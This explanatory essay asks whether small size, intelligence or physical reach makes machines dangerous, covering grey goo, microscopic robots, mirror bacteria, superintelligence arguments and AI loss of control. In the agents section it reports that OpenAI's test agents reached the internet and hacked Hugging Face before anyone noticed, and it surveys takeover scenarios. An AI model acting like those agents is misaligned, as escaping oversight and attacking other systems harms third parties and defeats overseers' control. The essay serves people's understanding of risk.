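# Size, intelligence and physical reach: what would make a machine dangerous

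## The question and where it came from

People have long asked what would make a machine dangerous to humanity as a whole, and they have given two main answers. One is small size, as in machines too tiny to see that copy themselves and spread like germs. The other is intelligence, as in machines of any size that outthink people. A less well-known answer is physical reach, meaning what a machine can do in the physical world through its own parts or through the people and devices that act on its output. The right answer determines where to put safeguards meant to keep machines under human control.

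### Size, intelligence and reach

The smallpox virus is about 300 nanometres long, so more than two hundred would fit end to end across a human hair. It has no mind, yet it helped bring down the Aztec civilisation. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos compares it with an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which is also mindless but several kilometres wide.

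When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, it ran on hardware that weighed more than a ton, and an IBM engineer had to sit at the board and move the pieces. A stronger engine now runs on a phone, but it can still only display a move, which someone may or may not play.

An armed quadcopter small enough to fit in a rucksack can kill someone. Its software needs very little intelligence to keep it level and follow a pilot's commands or a stored route.

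A thing can rank high on size, intelligence or physical reach and low on the other two, but one property might still lead to another. A small machine might slip unnoticed into places where a large one could not go. A machine that is intelligent enough might persuade or trick people into giving it access to tools they never meant it to have. Most of the current disagreement is about this last possibility and how long it would take.

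In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field that matters to them. A program that could outdo the best chemists, litigators, generals and salesmen would qualify, but a chess engine would not. Sotos calls software that is superhuman in only one field or a few a "savant", and he applies the word to both a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold.

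An *effector* is anything a mind uses to change the world, such as a hand, a robot arm, a bank account or a network connection. Sotos, a physician, calls effectors "peripheral systems" and the mind that drives them the "central system". He counts words as a peripheral system too, citing Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped to set off the American Revolution in 1776. If words count, a program that can only print text has an effector as soon as a reader acts on what it prints, and anyone it persuades is also an effector.

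*Physical reach* is the range of physical effects a system can cause through its effectors. A thermostat controls one boiler. If the same few lines of code controlled a regional power grid, they would affect millions of homes without being any more intelligent.

### Butler and Turing

Samuel Butler wrote about both the size and the supremacy of machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he sent in June 1863 to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler, later a novelist, was then farming sheep on a remote ranch. In the twenty years after 1860, at least three authors wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea.

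Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life and identifies "a diminution in the size of machines" as one of its evolutionary trends. He compares this to some of the lowest vertebrates, which were once far larger than their more highly organised living relatives. His example is the watch, which descends from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century. He suggests that clocks may one day go extinct, leaving only watches. He presents none of this as a threat. He sees shrinking as a sign of refinement and admires the watch as a "little creature".

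Butler bases his prediction that machines will rule on the "self-regulating, self-acting power" that people keep adding to them, which he expects to serve machines as intellect has served humanity. He supposes that humans will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and that the machines will treat them kindly because they need humans to breed, feed and mend them. If mankind disappeared, machines would fare as badly as Britain's people would if every other animal in the country died, or worse. This dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, which he thought remote but not impossible. Butler ends the letter by demanding the destruction of every machine, but his tone makes the demand hard to take entirely seriously. He reworked the watch passage in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where the writer of a treatise against machines fears what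 machines are becoming but none that already exist.

The first electronic computers filled rooms, and they frightened people. *Mocking AI Panic*, an essay on press coverage, quotes mid-1940s newspapers that warned of "the controlled monster" becoming "the monster in control". Most of the people who built the machines tried to calm these fears. In May and June 1951, five British computing pioneers gave talks on the BBC's Third Programme, a radio service for serious speech and music. Allan Jones examines the surviving texts in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (2004). Douglas Hartree told listeners that a computer follows its instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman compared it to a train, which "obeys" the points by going wherever they send it.

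Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, disagreed with them. He granted that a machine does only what people order it to do, but said that the people giving the orders need not know what will result. He thought it reasonable to call digital computers brains, at least potentially. In the same talk, he said that a computer can stand in for any rival calculating machine but will not replace "a bulldozer or a steam-engine or a telescope". A computer's universality covers information going in and coming out, so it needs other equipment to do physical work such as moving earth.

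In another radio talk of about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on a BBC discussion programme from Manchester, Turing went further. He expected that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way mentioned in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. A footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines in the novel never take control. Turing did not explain how greater intelligence would give machines control. He mentioned one human countermeasure, "turning off the power at strategic moments", which *Mocking AI Panic* recalls.

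### From grey goo to superintelligence

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described a new kind of machine to fear, *grey goo*, a mass of tiny self-replicating machines that consume living matter faster than anyone can stop them. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought this fear to a wide readership in *Wired* in April 2000, along with worries about robots and genetic engineering.

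Bostrom himself once ranked tiny machines as a more probable cause of human extinction than superintelligent ones. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) lists ways humanity might go extinct, roughly in order of probability. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, meaning engineering at the scale of molecules, comes first. In this scenario, a malicious person releases bacteria-sized robots that can feed on organic matter and multiply. Badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, after nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which we might be living. The accidental release of self-multiplying robots, known as grey goo, comes sixth. Bostrom offered the order only as a basis for discussion. The top scenario, though, involves an ordinary human mind with bad intentions as well as tiny, mindless machines.

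Alarm about nanotechnology in the British press peaked in the spring of 2003. *Nanotechnology* (2003), an article in the online magazine Spiked, lists headlines from that April, among them "Charles fears science could kill life on earth" in Scotland on Sunday. Time's *Little Worries* reported that the Prince of Wales planned a nanotechnology summit at his country house, and quoted a researcher on molecular self-assembly who called the idea of nanoscale devices taking over biological systems "absolutely silly". Fifteen months after the headlines, the Prince wrote in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology* that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and that planet-devouring robots smaller than viruses belonged in science fiction. He also cited Royal Society research in which only 29 per cent of people recognised the word "nanotechnology", so most of the British public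 can hardly have shared the alarm in the headlines.

Drexler was backing away from the scenario at about the same time. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper on safe manufacturing with molecular machines. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as an answer to the "overactive fear of grey goo".

In July 2008, midway through this change, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks for their best guesses about disasters before 2100 (*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008). The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 per cent for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 5 per cent for superintelligent AI, and 0.5 per cent for a nanotechnology accident, the grey goo case. For a disaster killing at least a million people, the median was 25 per cent for nanotechnology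 weapons and 10 per cent for AI. The survey was informal and left out people who gave no answer, so the figures show what one self-selected group thought and are little evidence of the real odds.

By 2014 superintelligence had become the most prominent concern. Bostrom's book came out that year, Elon Musk called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and within another year Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced similar concerns. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) found a similar shift in the New York Times, using paid crowd workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI or robots from thirty years of coverage. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the period. "Nanotechnology" was among the keywords most closely tied to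 AI articles in 2000–2004, as was "doomsday" in 2010–2015.

The evidence for that trend is limited. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and they counted a paragraph even if only one of three workers had marked it. Because they looked only at articles about AI, their data cannot show whether fear of tiny machines fell as fear of losing control rose.

### Agents and loss of control

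Bostrom's book concerned machines that nobody had built. In 2026 much of the worry is about products that people already use, chiefly AI agents. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a payment account. An agent asked about trains to Edinburgh may buy a ticket with the user's credit card, whereas a chatbot would only answer the question. Agents can also do skilled technical work, and in 2025 one placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

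People fear that such systems could lead to *loss of control*, a phrase specialists use more narrowly than most people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses it only for situations in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Copies of an agent running on computers around the world that nobody could trace or shut down would meet this definition, but an agent that deletes the wrong files before its owner stops it would not. In the middle of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI realized only afterwards that its agents had done it. This was a serious failure of oversight, but it doesn't meet the definition, since nothing suggests that OpenAI found regaining control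 impossible or extremely costly.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, words the idea a little differently, requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". It expressly includes cases in which people passively give up control as well as those in which AI systems work to undermine it. The definition would therefore cover a government that let software run its courts, benefits and power grid until no official knew how to take the work back, even if the software had never resisted anyone.

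The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that loss of control would require AI systems to have capabilities that could seriously undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Capability corresponds roughly to intelligence, and opportunity is close to physical reach. Neither intelligence nor reach by itself gives a system the propensity to do harm. The report's list does not include size, which worried the headline writers of 2003.

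This history raises three questions. Does a machine have to be small to be dangerous, or does smallness only help with certain jobs? Is superior intelligence enough, because a clever enough system would find its own means of acting on the world, or does someone have to supply them first? And should people who want to keep control of AI guard the systems' abilities and aims most closely, or the laboratories, factories, networks and bank accounts through which the systems could act?

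## What small size adds to a machine's danger

Small size makes a machine cheap to copy, easy for wind and water to carry, hard to notice, and hard to clean up after a spill.

Low cost is the easiest effect of small size to show. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan have built programmable robots smaller than a grain of salt, using the methods that mass-produce computer chips. Lassiter, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute*, expect such robots to cost less than a cent each.

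Wind can also carry a machine the size of a dust grain, so it needs no engine to travel. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, assumed a typical wind speed of 10 metres per second, which would carry dust to the opposite side of the globe in just over three weeks. He also estimated that about 20,000 tonnes of tiny self-replicating machines could build up on the seabed before instruments detected their heat, and that anyone sampling the seabed would have to tell them apart from a similar number of natural cells.

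The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, warned that cleaning up a single outbreak of grey goo would be expensive and might severely disrupt the affected area (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

A virus has the same four advantages. These advantages matter little when there are only a few machines, because a microscopic machine can move or damage only a microscopic amount of matter at a time. This is why people who fear tiny machines have always feared mainly that they would multiply.

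### Drexler's replicator

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a single replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. The replicator would have a billion atoms and an arm that could place a million per second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A bacterium takes about as long to reproduce in good conditions.

Working alone, the machine would make one copy every 1,000 seconds, or 36 in ten hours. But each copy also starts building, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours it has doubled 36 times, to about 69 billion machines.

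Even then, all 69 billion machines would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams if they consisted mostly of carbon, roughly as much as a large grain of sand. Drexler calculated that the population would weigh a ton within a day and outweigh the Earth within two, if the bottle of chemicals had not run dry long before. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that outside a bottle, tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

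Small size helps explain the speed, since a machine with fewer atoms takes less time to copy. A machine a million times heavier, with the same single arm, would need about 32 years per copy. But a larger machine can have more arms. Freitas cites a later calculation by Drexler in which a molecular factory makes its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, as fast as the speck in the bottle.

### What stops the doubling

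Self-replicating nanomachines loose in the environment would have to find their own raw materials and energy. Ordinary rock provides almost no energy. Freitas calculated that its natural radioactivity yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while nanomachine designs require at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Living matter contains both carbon and fuel, so he assumed that replicators would consume the world's plants, animals and microbes, whose total mass he estimated at about 5 trillion tonnes. If each replicator took 100 seconds to copy itself and nothing else limited their growth, the descendants of a single one would use up the available carbon in a little over two hours.

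Machines that copy themselves would run short of some elements. The designs Freitas examined contained 3.7 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, whereas the human body contains about 0.2 per cent. Machines built to those designs might take 19 to 41 times longer to copy themselves because they would have to gather enough sulphur. He thought designers could probably work around several other shortages by choosing different materials.

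Heat is a harder problem. Following an estimate by Drexler, Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, the energy in two and a half kilograms of fat. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate faster it has to get hotter. For the last doubling, in which the replicators consume the remaining half of the living world, his formula for the shortest possible time is

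$$t = \frac{E}{4\pi R^2 \varepsilon \sigma T^4 - P}$$

Here *E* is the heat that the last doubling releases, *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* measures how well the surface radiates, *σ* is a physical constant, *T* is the average surface temperature and *P* is the power arriving as sunlight. The denominator is the planet's spare capacity for shedding heat. If warming is limited to about 4°C, which Freitas considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, *t* is about 20 months. If the average temperature reaches 27°C, *t* falls to about four months. At 100°C, when the water in the replicators' food would boil, it is about twelve days.

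Freitas says the whole process takes 20 months, but in his table that is the length of the last doubling alone. By his own reasoning, the stage in which heat limits growth lasts about twice as long as its final doubling. In his 27°C example, replicators that copy themselves in 100 seconds reach this stage when they make up only a thousandth of one per cent of the mass of living things, and the remaining 17 doublings take seven months. The goo would therefore have to run very hot to finish in Drexler's "matter of days", and that heat would reveal it.

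The weak point in this calculation is the figure of 100 megajoules. Plants already use less, about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Drexler argued that near-perfect chemistry might in theory need only 0.1 megajoules, in which case the last doubling could take about 17 minutes without producing enough heat to boil anything. Freitas replied that no known design could do this. His limit therefore depends on the state of engineering, and a much better engineer might exceed it.

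Readers on internet mailing lists raised other objections within weeks. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, thought the 20-month scenario made no sense, because people would eventually notice the goo anyway. He found a faster, hotter version more plausible (quoted in Lorrey 2000, in the thread *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*). He also complained that Freitas matched crude attackers, less efficient than green plants, against superb defenders that would check every cell on the planet. Yudkowsky (2000), who later became known for his warnings about AI, agreed with him in the same thread. On another list, McCluskey (2000) doubted that heat would hold the goo back as Freitas assumed.

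Finney's complaint about the defenders seems right. Waste heat would slow the goo and warn people about it, but someone would still have to stop it, and nobody has built the machines that Freitas expected to do so.

### Accident and intent

Heat and materials limit a replicator that already exists, but building one would be very difficult. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed five functions that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny package:

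- mobility, to travel through the environment
- a shell, to keep out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals
- control, meaning a full set of blueprints and a computer to interpret them
- metabolism, to break down whatever it finds into simple feedstock
- fabrication, to turn the feedstock into new machines.

A molecular factory would need tiny fabricators, but they would depend on the factory for feedstock and instructions and would stop working if removed. An engineer making useful products would have no reason to add the other functions, so a factory is very unlikely to produce goo by mistake. The list does not include intelligence, since "control" here means only the ability to follow a blueprint.

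Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper reached a similar conclusion on economic grounds. Factories that do not replicate are simpler and more efficient, so nobody has an incentive to do the hard work of building a runaway replicator. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He wished he had given it a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", and had sooner described molecular manufacturing as the work of a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

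But in the same article he wrote that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, and he and Phoenix thought that people could build runaway replicators "with great difficulty and little incentive". They wanted to ban building anything of the kind. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw almost no military or commercial use for grey goo, but it worried about blackmail, and about hobbyists like those who release computer viruses to see what happens. Grey goo therefore remains possible as a weapon or act of vandalism, but someone would have to want it badly enough to solve all five engineering problems.

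### Self-replication as the common danger

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had already argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that the danger came from machines copying themselves, whatever their size. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might reproduce. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot can become many. He had spent much of his career on computer networks, where programs also copy themselves out of control. He thought those programs could at worst disable a machine or a network, whereas runaway copying in the newer technologies could do great damage in the physical world.

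Joy also worried that the new technologies would let small groups with the right knowledge cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected these technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities. He rejected Drexler's proposed shield of protective nanomachines because it might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Instead, he proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up research into the most dangerous technologies, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

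Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. More than twenty-six years later, nobody has built one. His argument is stronger for engineered organisms, which inherit the ability to reproduce from the cells used to make them.

In 2003, the physicist Freeman Dyson reviewed Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* in The New York Review of Books. In the novel, swarms of nanorobots chase the hero as fast as he can run. Dyson pointed out that air drag slows small fliers more than large ones. As a rough rule, top speed is proportional to length, so a robot the size of a red blood cell could manage at most a tenth of an inch per second, "barely fast enough to chase a snail". Too little sunlight would fall on its surface to power its movements. The robots would have to be as big as insects to behave like a swarm of them.

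Freitas had assumed a very powerful motor for the machine's size and allowed flight at about 10 metres per second, some four thousand times Dyson's limit. Even if Dyson was right, his objection applies only to machines that fly under their own power. Replicators could instead drift on the wind, as pollen does. They would have trouble hunting a particular person that way, but they could still spread.

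Dyson agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, but he thought they came from the growth of biological knowledge and that nanorobots and other gadgets were irrelevant. He opposed relinquishment because he considered it a form of censorship. He preferred a voluntary moratorium like that of the 1970s, when biologists stopped gene-splicing experiments for ten months while they worked out safety rules.

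### Mirror bacteria

A warning published by 38 scientists in *Science* in December 2024 fits Dyson's view of where the danger lies. It concerned mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The scientists warned that it might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences depend on recognising the shapes of ordinary molecules. Viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to stop it.

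The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some of them had earlier hoped to create mirror life themselves, so their warning is harder to attribute to professional rivalry. However, they were judging an organism that nobody has been able to study.

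A mirror bacterium would have no mind, and its makers would not have to solve the five engineering problems of grey goo from scratch. Bacteria already have a shell, a metabolism, a blueprint and the means to build copies, and they travel well enough. Freitas's heat alarm would not help, because it relies on grey goo having to consume a large part of the living world, whereas a germ can kill its host while using only a tiny fraction of the host's body.

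### The smallest programmable robots

Artificial machines of that size are much less capable. The Penn and Michigan robots measure up to 270 by 340 by 50 micrometres, about the size of a paramecium, a large single-celled organism. Their solar cells supply 75 nanowatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of what a smartwatch uses, according to Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025). Swimming takes about 60 nanowatts. The robots have no moving parts and move by driving electric current through the liquid around them.

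Each robot can store 32 instructions of 11 bits and 16 pieces of data of 8 bits, and it has four 8-bit registers for the values it is working on. That makes 512 bits, enough for 64 letters of plain text. The robot's small power supply limits its memory. Transistors leak a little current even when idle, and the dense memory in ordinary electronics leaks too much for that supply. The designers had to use larger transistors that leak less, and few of them fit on the robot. To save space, they created single commands, such as "measure the temperature", that each replace dozens of ordinary instructions.

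This is enough for simple behaviour. Lassiter and colleagues programmed a robot to compare each temperature reading with the one before. The robot swam in an arc if the water had become colder and turned on the spot if it had become warmer. When the team cooled the area around it, the robot wandered until it found warmer water. When they reversed the temperature difference, it set off again in the opposite direction.

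In these tests the robots typically swam at 3 to 5 micrometres per second, so a millimetre took about four minutes. Penn Engineering gives a top speed of one body length per second, which is many times faster. Its announcement also covers a second paper, which may explain the difference. The robots need liquid to swim in and a lamp to power them. In GRASP Lab's *This tiny swimming robot can think for itself* (2024), Daniel Goldman, a physicist who was not involved in the work, compared the clean, flat dish in which an earlier version swam to a "kiddie pool". The robots cannot copy themselves, and making more requires a commercial chip factory and a laboratory with etching equipment.

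Cornell University has robots only 40 to 70 micrometres long that respond to electronic signals. On 4 December 2026 it announced a project with three other universities to make microscopic robots fully programmable and able to work in teams. *Cornell leads $15 million effort to build teams of microscopic robots* (2026) lists the intended uses as detecting fungal infections in crops and finding tumour cells in tissue.

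### The trade-off between size and mind

Larger robots have more power but spend most of it on moving. In November 2026 MIT announced a featherweight flying robot that carries its own sensors and computer (Zewe, 2026, *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers*). *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing* (2026) gives a power budget for a robot of this kind, with 94 per cent going to the parts that drive the wings. The robot carried no battery, and adding one with its electronics would mean making the whole machine 15 to 35 per cent larger. Drones weighing about 30 grams do carry batteries, but *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) finds that their motors use about 95 per cent of the energy, leaving at most 0.3 watts for sensing, computing and control.

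The strongest AI models need vastly more power and memory than a Penn and Michigan robot has. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers, can draw 700 watts and has 80 gigabytes of memory. That is about nine billion times the robot's power and more than a billion times its memory, and a large data centre holds many thousands of such chips. Lassiter and colleagues think a more advanced manufacturing process could give their robots nearly 100 times as much memory, but the H100 would still have over ten million times more.

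A powerful computer elsewhere could make up for how little computing power fits on a tiny machine. The Penn and Michigan robots already receive their programs as flashes of light from a base station, which can send different instructions to different groups. A computer could direct a great many robots this way, but they would have to stay within range of its signals, and the data centre would be easy to find even if the robots were hard to spot.

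Software can also be copied easily, without any small machinery. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model as files totalling roughly 700 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can carry in about an hour and a half. Running the copy is harder, since it would take about nine H100s just to hold the model in memory. More copies stop being useful once there are no computers left to run them, just as Drexler's replicator would have to stop copying itself when its bottle of chemicals ran out. Joy thought such copying could at worst disable a machine or a network, but the harm from that depends on what the network controls.

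Small size is not necessary for danger. A nuclear missile is large, software has no fixed size, and Drexler's desktop factory could in theory make its own mass as quickly as the microscopic replicator he imagined in a bottle of chemicals. Small size is not sufficient either, since a tiny robot that costs a cent but cannot feed or copy itself poses little danger. It becomes a serious danger in something that can survive and multiply in the open, and so far only biology has produced anything that can. If a superintelligence one day designed a non-living equivalent, as some people fear, the tiny machines would be its effectors, but the danger would have begun with the superintelligence and the equipment it used to build the first one.

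## The argument that superior intelligence is enough

Many people who fear superintelligence think it would be dangerous even if it began with no robots, weapons or tiny machines under its control. They usually argue from a comparison between humans and other animals. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a short version in TimesLIVE's *'Machines will take over and destroy us'* (2015). He said that humans steer the future because they are the smartest species, even though others are stronger and faster, and that "when machines become smarter, we'll be handing them the steering wheel."

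### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans decide the fate of animals that are stronger and faster than they are.
2. Humans can do this because they are more intelligent than those animals.
3. Machines could become much more intelligent than humans.
4. Therefore, machines could come to decide the fate of humans.

The argument doesn't account for how long it takes to turn intelligence into power. Our species existed for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. If machines took that long, nobody would need to hurry. Anyone who uses the argument as a warning must therefore also assume that machines would gain power before people could notice and respond.

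The argument also leaves out goals. A dog's owner decides its fate, and most pet dogs live well. Machines that could decide our fate would threaten us only if their goals conflicted with ours. Whether machines would have that power and whether their goals would conflict with ours are separate questions.

The premise about machines overtaking humans has the most direct support of those stated. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a computer's clock can tick 2 billion times. Signals in the brain travel at a few hundred metres a second, about a million times slower than light in an optical link. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Speed and size are not the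 same as intelligence, but these figures give little reason to think that human brains are near the limit of possible intelligence.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, rejects the whole comparison. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026), he argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty or virtue than a measurable quantity. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in 1983 that people have several separate intelligences, such as linguistic, spatial and musical. Carlsmith had already answered this kind of objection by pointing out that houses also differ in many ways, but a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. He uses "intelligence" only as shorthand for abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and invites anyone who dislikes the word to substitute the list. Kaplan's objection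 is a good reason to distrust a single score for machine intelligence, but a machine that was better than people at everything on Carlsmith's list would worry people whether or not they called it intelligent.

### Versions of the argument

The day after his book *March of the Machines* was published in March 1997, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, set out its main claim in a Times Higher Education article, *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997). He wrote that many animals are more powerful or faster than humans, so humans must dominate because of their intelligence, and that machines will soon be more intelligent than humans. He told readers to prepare for a life of slavery, with human farms and perhaps human pets.

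Warwick makes two concessions in the same article that weaken this claim. The first is that if someone were born with a thousand times the normal human brain power, other people could end the threat by drowning this superhuman in the Thames at night. The second is that intelligent networks with no physical means of action would be limited to running banks, stock exchanges and trade. In the scenario he feared, such networks would get much of their power from people, who would connect them to missiles and pilotless aircraft and come to depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

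According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that our fate could come to depend on a superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. To explain why this might happen quickly, Bostrom quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". This would make the machines more intelligent very quickly, but they would not necessarily gain power as quickly.

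Stephen Hawking argued that a machine could harm people without malice, by pursuing a goal that happened to hurt them and not caring that it did. He compared it to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who may flood an anthill without hating ants, and urged people not to put humanity in the ants' position. But the example assumes that the machine is already in charge of the dam. An equally clever person without the project manager's budget, workforce and concrete could not flood the anthill.

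The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls his version of the argument the "gorilla problem". In *Human Compatible* (2019), he observes that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, which turned out badly for gorillas. He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Russell treats this as a problem that engineers might solve, and much of his book proposes a solution. Carlsmith says humans might do better than the apes did because people can control many parts of the process by which they build AI and give it power, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He adds that this control may be inadequate.

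Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He told CNN that there are "very few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In August 2026 he was still warning that the smarter AI gets, the harder it will be to control (*Godfather of AI*, Egan 2026).

Hinton's remark is a rule of thumb about control in general, and it has many exceptions among humans. A brilliant prisoner stays in his cell if the door is strong enough, and many clever people take orders from less clever ones. Hinton himself has mentioned the exception of a baby, who gets its mother to do what it needs. The baby doesn't have to outwit her, because she wants it to thrive. Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026) covers Hinton's proposal that people should give up on controlling superintelligent AI and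 try to make it care for them as a mother does. The example of the baby suggests that a machine more intelligent than people could be safe if it had the right goals, but it doesn't show how to instil them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most confident version of this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would have goals its makers never chose and would win any conflict with humanity. They do not claim to know how it would win. They compare this to a weak chess player facing the best chess program, who can be sure of losing without being able to predict the program's moves.

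This comparison is weaker than it seems because both players in a chess game start with the same pieces. A beginner with a full set could probably beat a grandmaster who had only a king and two pawns. In the real world, a clever agent can sometimes acquire more resources or find an action that nobody knew was possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would do both. The comparison with chess cannot show that they are right, because the rules do not allow a player to buy, steal or negotiate for extra pieces.

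### Why humans became powerful

All these versions except Hawking's and Hinton's rely on the claim that intelligence explains human dominance. Carlsmith calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, he notes, but they have never decided the fate of mice. Greater intelligence does not always bring control. It might do so only beyond some threshold, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees have not. The best candidate for that threshold is the ability to build on what others have learned.

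The journalist Timothy B. Lee tests the claim with a thought experiment in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023). He imagines sending a modern human back 100,000 years to live near a tribe of Neanderthals. Even an expert on modern weapons would lack the time and materials to make a gun before the Neanderthals killed him or he starved. Lee concludes that intelligence gave humans power mainly by letting them form larger and more complex societies. Some of these grew big enough to support full-time miners and metalworkers, who made better tools and weapons than their neighbours had. Today thousands of specialists build aircraft carriers and launch satellites, using tools that other specialists made with tools of their own.

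The experiment is flawed because Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, so the traveller may be little more intelligent than the people he meets. He knows far more than they do, but his knowledge does him no good without a society around him. The story therefore illustrates the limits of knowledge more than the limits of vastly superior intelligence.

Evidence about how people learn gives Lee's conclusion better support. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success to *cumulative culture*, the skills and knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders starved in the Australian interior in 1861, near Aboriginal people who lived there comfortably. The explorers ate nardoo, a local plant, but did not prepare it safely. They were as intelligent as the local people but lacked their inherited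 knowledge. Carlsmith cites Henrich when he says that a single human with no help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), which models how brains and culture might evolve together, strictly defines cumulative culture as knowledge that no individual could have invented alone in a lifetime. To apply this definition, the study estimates how likely an animal with its species' average brain size would be to work out alone as much useful knowledge as the average member of its group has. This is obviously very unlikely for humans, since nobody could work out alone how to smelt iron, breed wheat, write and sail.

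Henrich and his colleague Michael Muthukrishna go further and describe societies as having a "collective brain". *Small steps for mankind* (2023) summarises their account, in which an inventor is less a lone genius than someone in whom previously separate ideas meet. They expect large, well-connected populations to innovate more.

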